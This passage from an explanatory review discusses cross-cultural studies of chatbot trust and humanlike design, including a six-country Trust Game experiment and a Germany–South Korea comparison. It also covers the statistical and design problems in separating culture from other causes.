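If a player sends 40 points, the chatbot receives 120. The player then finishes with 110 points if the chatbot returns 50, or 60 if it returns nothing. Participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximize its own points, so the number of points sent is a reasonable measure of trust.

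People sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the plainest one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The researchers also ruled out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more in either direction, so the non-significant result doesn't simply mean that the study was too small to detect an effect of that size. Participants wrote more messages to the most humanlike version (by 0.25 standard deviations), but it also wrote more to them, which may have kept the conversation going.

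Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust failed to rise because the more humanlike versions seemed no more competent and no closer to participants' values. People may enjoy a friendly chatbot without thinking it gives better answers or will treat them fairly in a game.

### Opposite reactions in Brazil and Japan

An average effect of zero can occur when effects in different countries cancel out. In Brazil, more humanlike design increased people's engagement, their wish to use the chatbot again, their sense of it as a friend and the trust they reported. In Japan, the version with a humanlike presentation but a factual manner lowered people's wish to use the chatbot again, their sense of it as a friend and their reported trust. The contrast in trust comes from survey answers, and the researchers do not mention a similar one in the Trust Game.

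A difference in how people react to a design change is stronger evidence than a difference in average ratings. Suppose people in two countries rate two versions of a chatbot:

| | Plain version | Humanlike version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 3.2 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Country Q | 3.9 | 3.7 | −0.2 |

Country Q's average is 0.4 points higher, but this may only mean that people there rate generously. If they add half a point to every rating, their real opinions are 3.4 and 3.2, and they like the chatbot slightly less than people in P do. The change is still −0.2, because the extra half point cancels out. Anything else that shifts both ratings equally, such as clumsy grammar in the local language, also cancels out. Because the researchers assign the versions, the people rating each one within a country should be alike apart from chance.

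Midpoint responding can still shrink an effect, and ratings have little room to rise if people already rate the plain version close to 5. But neither turns a rise into a fall, so opposite reactions in different countries are more convincing than reactions that differ only in strength.

Differences between the samples could produce even opposite reactions. Suppose that in every country a humanlike design raises the ratings of people under 35 by 0.4 and lowers those of older people by 0.2. If 80% of one country's participants are under 35, the average change there is

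0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.28

If only 20% of people in another country are under 35, the average change there is −0.08. The average change then has opposite signs in the two countries, although people of the same age react identically in both.

The design change may also differ between languages. Japanese speakers show politeness through verb endings, and casual forms can sound rude from a stranger. An instruction to write informally could therefore make a chatbot friendlier in Portuguese but impolite in Japanese. The researchers had experts check that the versions were realistic and consistent across languages, but equally informal versions can still give more offence in one language than in another.

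Finally, a cultural difference other than individualism or uncertainty avoidance could be the cause. Brazil and Japan have similar individualism scores (38 and 46 on Hofstede's scale, 52 and 60 on the newer index), and both score high on uncertainty avoidance (76 and 92). If either dimension determined how people react to humanlike design, we would expect a sharper contrast between the United States and Brazil, which are 53 points apart on Hofstede's individualism scale and 30 points apart on uncertainty avoidance.

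Uncertainty avoidance fits the reaction in Japan but not in Brazil. The humanlike presentation made the speed and length of replies less predictable, and the Japanese, who have the highest uncertainty avoidance score of the six countries, reacted badly to it. Brazilians have the second highest score but reacted well to humanlike design.

To explain the Japanese result, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also suggest that people used to humanlike machines have higher expectations and notice when a chatbot's friendliness is fake. This would reconcile the result with signs that the Japanese are open to treating machines as living things, such as Buddhist funerals for Sony's robot dog AIBO. But the experiment did not test this idea, and Japanese adults in Folk and colleagues' survey did not report more exposure to advanced technology than Americans did. The Japanese participants also did not find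 the humanlike versions significantly more human, so they may have disliked the informality or the uneven replies rather than any resemblance to a person.

### How firm the country results are

The researchers warn against drawing definite conclusions about single countries, because only about 100 people in each country used each version. If we measure ratings in standard deviations, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 100 is

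√(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14

With groups of this size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The rise in humanlikeness across all six countries was smaller, at about 0.32.

To show that Brazilians and Japanese react differently, researchers have to compare the effects in the two countries. That comparison involves four groups of 100, so the standard error grows to 0.20. Suppose the effect is 0.30 in one country and 0.10 in another. The first is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is only one standard error, which could easily be chance. For the same reason, we cannot conclude much from the fact that humanlike design made the chatbot seem significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India and Japan.

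If the effects were 0.30 in Brazil and −0.30 in Japan, the difference would be three standard errors and much harder to dismiss. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues estimated the effects separately for each country and reported no direct test of the difference.

Comparing three versions with the plainest chatbot on six outcomes in six countries gives 108 comparisons, and about five of these would be significant even if the design had no effect anywhere. In both Brazil and Japan, several outcomes moved in the same direction, but this could still be due to chance. The outcomes are related, since people who trust a chatbot are also likely to want to use it again, and all the comparisons in a country share one baseline group. If the 100 Japanese participants who got the plainest version happened to be unusually fond of chatbots, the other versions would look worse on every outcome.

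### Trust in Germany and South Korea

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, Germany and South Korea were both in the group that found the chatbot less humanlike. Said, Kang and Potinteu compared the same two countries on trust and user experience in *The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception*, and found a difference. They recruited 297 people and tested ExplainitAI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

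The chatbot covered topics including health, entertainment and disputed social questions such as migration. The researchers also varied the contextual information in its explanations. Koreans trusted the chatbot more than Germans did, reported a better experience with it and saw AI more as an opportunity. Across the study, participants trusted AI less on disputed social questions than on health or entertainment.

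The higher Korean ratings fit the idea that people in less individualistic countries rate chatbots higher, since South Korea scores 18 on individualism and Germany 67. They do not fit the idea that uncertainty avoidance makes people wary of chatbots, because South Korea scores higher on it (85) than Germany (65). Together with the earlier result, the ratings suggest that trust doesn't depend only on how human a chatbot seems.

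But this is a difference in averages, so response style or the quality of GPT-4's German and Korean could explain it. Koreans may also have already had higher hopes for AI in general. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) describes an earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which South Korea stood out for emphasizing AI's usefulness. The same paper notes that Germany's national AI strategy treats AI as a potentially high-risk technology and stresses human rights. Germans who have followed the debate on these issues might be more cautious about any chatbot, even if they are no more individualist than Koreans.

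Said and colleagues also found that the effects of country, topic and type of explanation depended on one another. This is closer to the evidence that changing a chatbot's design can provide, and there is a cultural reason to expect it. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) summarizes research in which Koreans wanted more contextual information than Americans did when explaining people's behaviour. If the same is true of chatbot explanations, adding context should raise ratings more in South Korea than in Germany.

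That preference has no obvious connection with uncertainty avoidance, and other work in the same review makes the dimension harder to apply. It found that people in East Asia preferred indirect advice, such as "Drinking water may alleviate headaches", while people in Western countries preferred the direct "Drink water." Japan and South Korea score high on uncertainty avoidance, so one might expect people there to prefer the firmer version. Much of this work concerned robots. People may also like the softer wording because it is polite, not because it is less certain.

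The topics could also have produced an interaction without any difference in values. Migration has been a bitter subject in German elections, so a German may look for bias in an answer that a Korean reads as neutral information. The sample size is another limitation. If participants were split evenly between the two countries and two kinds of explanation, each combination would have about 75 people before the researchers divided them by topic.

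## Study designs that can separate culture from other causes

Germany and South Korea differ in individualism and uncertainty avoidance, but also in language, politics and experience with technology. If Koreans rate a chatbot higher, any of these differences could explain the result. With only two countries, anything that differs between them correlates perfectly with their average ratings. Surveying more Germans and Koreans would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't show which difference causes it.

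Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a culture, so they can mistake other differences between groups for cultural ones. Leung and van de Vijver (2008) give an example in *Strategies for strengthening causal inferences in cross-cultural research*. Authoritarian parenting was associated with better school results in Hong Kong but worse ones in Australia and the United States. Parents' education could explain what looked like a difference in values. The Hong Kong parents had much less education, and authoritarian parenting was also associated with better results among less educated Australian and American parents.

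Researchers can rule out some explanations by choosing groups in which a cultural dimension and a competing explanation vary separately, as Fischer and colleagues did for app reviews. The groups can even come from one country. In a study that Leung and van de Vijver describe, Kurman compared religious and non-religious Israelis, some from cities and some from kibbutzim, which are collective communities. The city and kibbutz groups differed in individualism, and the religious and non-religious groups differed in how much they valued modesty. Kurman found that people's tendency to see themselves in a flattering light was related to modesty but not to individualism.

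### Why ten countries are too few

With more countries, researchers can test whether ratings rise or fall with a country score. The correlation of 0.52 that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found between cultural distance from the United States and humanlikeness ratings had a p-value of 0.127. To test a correlation r across n countries, researchers calculate

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With ten countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level (t > 2.31). The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.52 runs from about −0.16 to 0.87, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one.

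If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of ten countries would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 29 countries, or about 85 if the true correlation were 0.3. *Estimation of country-level effects in cross-national survey research using multilevel modelling* (Damian, Meuleman and van Oorschot, 2022) reports similar results from simulations. Thirty countries were enough to detect a large effect (0.5) but gave only a 40% chance of detecting a medium one (0.25).

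Adding people does little to help, because people in the same country resemble one another. If each country contributes m people and a share ρ of the variation lies between countries, the sample carries about as much information about the overall average as

total number of people / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent people. For 1,000 people in ten countries, with 5% of the variation between countries, this is

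1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 168

Surveying 10,000 people in each country, or 100,000 in all, would raise the figure only to 200. Spreading the original 1,000 people over 50 countries would raise it to 513.

This penalty affects national averages and tests of country scores. It matters much less when researchers compare randomly assigned versions of a chatbot within each country, because national differences in average ratings then cancel out.

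### A model with a country score and a personal score

A multilevel model takes account of the fact that people belong to countries, and can include a country score and a personal score on the same dimension:

rating = a + b × personal score + g × country score + u + e

Here u is anything else that shifts all the ratings in a country, and e is anything else that affects one person's rating. If the country score is the average of the personal scores in that country, then b is the difference in ratings between people in the same country whose personal scores are one point apart, and g is the difference between people with the same personal score in countries whose scores are one point apart.

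In the earlier example of nine people in three countries, b is 1 and g is −1.5, so people with the same personal score rate the chatbot lower in more individualist countries. The slope across the country averages is the sum of the two coefficients, −0.5.

If individualism affects ratings only through people's own values, b should differ from zero and g should not. If g differs from zero, something about the country matters beyond each person's values. That could be other people's expectations, but it could also be wealth, polite use of the rating scale or the quality of the chatbot in the local language.

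The model estimates b from thousands of people but g from a handful of countries. Bryan and Jenkins, in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, show this by splitting the calculation into two steps. Researchers first estimate a level for each country, adjusting for differences between individuals, then test whether these levels rise or fall with the country score. The sample size in the second step is the number of countries.

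With few countries, the standard error of g also tends to be too small, so effects appear statistically significant too often. The textbooks that Bryan and Jenkins reviewed recommend minimums ranging from 10 to 50 groups. In one set of simulations they cite, 10 groups were enough for unbiased coefficient estimates, but accurate standard errors required at least 50.

### Neighbouring countries are not independent cases

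Even 50 countries may provide less evidence than 50 independent cases would. Neighbours exchange ideas and share a climate, and distant countries can share ancestors. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart, but Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) note in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* that both inherited languages and customs from the same Polynesian population. If both countries score high on a value and rate a chatbot highly, they may not be two independent pieces of evidence that the value affects ratings, because their shared history may explain the match.

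A survey about using chatbots for emotional support has the same problem. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) reports that people in the United Kingdom and the United States had clearly more favourable views than people in five mainland European countries. Germany, France and Spain did not differ significantly from one another. The survey is therefore closer to a comparison of two groups than of seven countries, and individualism is only one of many things the British and Americans share. The Netherlands had the lowest scores, although Hofstede rates it as the most individualist of the five mainland countries.

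Claessens and colleagues simulated pairs of variables across 236 nations, with neither variable affecting the other. When nearby nations strongly resembled each other on both variables, an ordinary regression found a significant relationship up to 77% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. They then reanalysed twelve published correlations using models that account for how close countries are geographically and how closely related their languages are. Six of the twelve became compatible with no relationship.

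*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) uses simulations to show that applying such corrections by default can remove bias, make no difference, or introduce bias, depending on what causes what. If related countries share a value that does affect ratings, a correction for relatedness may remove much of the variation needed to detect the effect. Researchers therefore need to state why they expect countries to resemble each other before they choose a correction.

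### Measuring the value in each person

Psychologists studying other topics have compared people from different countries who hold a value equally strongly. Leung and van de Vijver give the example of a 1989 study by Earley on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Americans loafed more than Chinese participants, but the difference disappeared once Earley adjusted for each person's individualism.

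Brockner and colleagues found that fair procedures affected Chinese participants more than Americans. This difference also disappeared after they adjusted for how connected people felt to others. As a further check, they looked at Americans alone and found that those who felt more connected reacted more strongly to fair procedures. This check largely avoids the reference-group effect, since people from the same country are more likely to judge themselves by the same standard.

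As in any mediation analysis, an unmeasured trait could still cause both the value and the rating, but researchers can calculate how strong that trait would have to be to produce the whole result. Epidemiologists do this routinely, but as of 2008, Leung and van de Vijver knew of no cross-cultural study that had.

### Assigning a language to bilingual people

Although researchers cannot assign people a nationality, they can assign the language in which bilingual people answer a questionnaire. Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, surveyed 3,419 students in 24 countries, assigning half of the students in each country a questionnaire in English and the other half one in their native language. The differences between countries were smaller in English on 64 of the 68 questions, and significantly smaller on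 58.

Random assignment should make the two groups in each country alike in values, income and education, so language is the likely cause of a difference in their ratings. It is less clear how language has this effect. A language may bring to mind the culture associated with it, or people may give less distinctive answers when they are unsure of the wording.

Language can affect behaviour as well as answers on a scale. In an experiment summarized in *Language in International Business & Management*, students played a prisoner's dilemma more competitively in English than in Dutch.

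Studies of AI have used parts of this design. In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs for Persuasive Co-Writing* (2025), English–Spanish bilinguals used an AI writing assistant in both languages, some starting in English and others in Spanish. Varying the order avoids a weakness of Armagan-Bogatekin's study, in which everyone talked to ChatGPT in Turkish first. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of people who switch between four languages, the chatbot opened every conversation in English. The researchers call varying the opening language the most important follow-up.

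Studies that ask bilinguals to rate a chatbot in each language are complicated by the fact that its answers change along with the language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) examined AI models' advice on 100 questions in 12 languages and found that its style depended on whether the models wrote in the native language or relied on a persona. If bilinguals rate a chatbot higher in Spanish, the reason may be that the Spanish answers suit them better.

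Researchers can separate these causes by having professionals translate a fixed set of chatbot answers, then assigning each rater a language for the answers and, independently, a language for the rating questions. If ratings change only with the language of the questions, the difference comes from how people respond to the questionnaire rather than from the answers they read.

### Prompting a cultural frame

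Priming means bringing an idea to mind before people do a task. Hong and colleagues showed people in Hong Kong either American or Chinese cultural icons and then asked them to explain events. Leung and van de Vijver report that those who saw American icons put more weight on causes within the person, such as character, which is more typical of Americans. A group that saw no icons fell in between.

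Cultural icons may bring to mind wealth, films or politics as well as individualism. Trafimow and colleagues used a narrower prompt, asking American students to think either about what they had in common with their family and friends or about what made them different. Students who thought about what they had in common later described themselves more often by social ties, such as religion or home town. This happened among students with Chinese names and those with European names.

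Researchers could use the same prompt to get people thinking about family before they rate a warm and a plain chatbot. If collectivism makes people value warmth more, the prompt should increase the warm chatbot's advantage in ratings. Finding no effect would be only weak evidence against this, because a few minutes' thought is a poor substitute for growing up in a society. A positive result would show that thinking about family can influence ratings, but not that collectivism explains a national gap.

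Researchers can also change the situation instead of the person's frame of mind. Chinese people typically prefer mediation to a binding decision by a third party more strongly than Americans do. Morris and colleagues suspected that this was because Chinese people expected mediation to work better. When the researchers described the other side in a dispute as disagreeable and emotional, both groups preferred a binding decision and the cultural difference disappeared.

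### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a fixed description that everyone rates on the same scale they use for their own experience. These ratings show how each person uses the scale. In a chatbot study, the vignettes could be three transcripts in which a program solves none, half or all of a user's problems. The figures below are invented ratings by one person in each of two countries.

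| | Person in Country A | Person in Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript with no problems solved | 2 | 1 |
| Transcript with half the problems solved | 4 | 2 |
| Transcript with all the problems solved | 5 | 4 |
| The chatbot they used themselves | 4 | 3 |

The person in A rates their own chatbot higher than the person in B does, but gives it the same rating as the middling transcript. The person in B rates theirs between the middling transcript and the best one. Researchers can convert these positions to scores on a new scale, from 1 (below the worst transcript) to 7 (above the best). The person in A scores 4 and the person in B scores 5, which reverses the order. Unlike standardizing ratings within each person, this method can detect when people in one country really are more satisfied.

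The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for the transcripts as for their own chatbot, and that people everywhere see the same quality in each transcript. The second assumption fails if the transcripts differ in something that cultures value differently, such as warmth. Transcripts that differ in the number of problems solved are safer, although people may still disagree about what counts as solved.

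### Changing one feature of the response

The designs described so far help establish who rates responses differently and why. To find out what in a response people are reacting to, researchers need responses that differ only in the feature that a cultural dimension is supposed to make important.

*Chatbots language design* (2021) describes two sets of replies to tourists that gave the same information in different wording. Participants compared matching replies and rated their appropriateness, their credibility and the overall experience. Certain features of the wording were related to all three ratings. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to a condition that varied either warmth and competence or two kinds of empathy. Each quality had three levels, and every participant had 18 exchanges with the chatbot.

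Neither study varied how certain the chatbot sounded, which is the feature most relevant to uncertainty avoidance.

The test is more convincing if it includes a second feature that the dimension should not affect. Leung and van de Vijver illustrate this with deaths after the Athens earthquake of 1981. Deaths from heart disease rose but deaths from cancer did not, as we would expect if sudden stress was the cause. A general problem with the records would probably have affected both.

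### A complete design for uncertainty avoidance

A dislike of ambiguity could lead people to favour either confident or hedged answers, so researchers would need to register a prediction in advance. They might predict, for example, that people high in uncertainty avoidance will choose confident answers more often.

The researchers would start with 20 everyday questions, each with advice that is probably, but not certainly, right. For ten questions, they would write a confident and a hedged version of the same advice. For the other ten, they would write a warm and a plain version as a comparison. The two versions in each pair would have the same length and content. In each language, a separate group would read the confident and hedged versions and estimate how likely the advice was to be right. If readers took "may help" to mean a 60% chance in one language and 80% in another, the researchers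 would rewrite the answers until the estimates matched.

Participants would choose between the two versions for each question, with the order shuffled. They would also have a short live conversation, then rate their satisfaction with it and with three anchoring transcripts. Afterwards they would respond to separate sets of statements about discomfort with ambiguity and attachment to rules, because existing measures of uncertainty avoidance treat these differently. Half of the statements would be reversed to cancel out the tendency to agree regardless of content.

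To test whether discomfort with ambiguity makes people choose confident answers, researchers could have experts check all the advice and tell a random half of participants about the check. If it does, people with high and low uncertainty avoidance scores should differ less in their preference for confident answers when they know the advice was checked.

The study would need about 30 countries with 200 people each. This could detect a correlation of about 0.04 between personal scores and choices within countries, but a correlation across countries would have to be about 0.5 or larger. Comparing pairs of similar countries would help separate culture from other causes. Taiwan and Singapore are both rich, have many Mandarin speakers and score similarly on Hofstede's individualism (17 and 20), but they differ widely on uncertainty avoidance (69 and 8). Dutch speakers in Belgium and the Netherlands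 would make another pair, since the two countries have similar individualism scores (75 and 80) but different uncertainty avoidance scores (94 and 53). No pair matches on everything, so the researchers would need many pairs. Where enough people are bilingual, they would also assign each participant's language at random.

The main explanations predict different results:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
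|---|---|
| Within countries, people with higher personal scores choose confident answers more often, and people with equal scores choose alike across countries | Uncertainty avoidance as a personal value |
| Countries differ in these choices, but personal scores make no difference | Local customs, wealth or another feature of the country |
| Countries differ just as much in choices between warm and plain answers | A broader difference in taste |
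| Bilingual people's choices change with the assigned language | Language or wording |
| Countries differ in satisfaction ratings but not after adjustment with the anchoring transcripts | Different use of the rating scale |

The second result would not rule out uncertainty avoidance entirely, since, as Jang and colleagues argued, a society's values may affect people who do not share them. But a comparison of 30 countries could separate this effect from that of wealth only if uncertainty avoidance and wealth were not closely related in the countries chosen.
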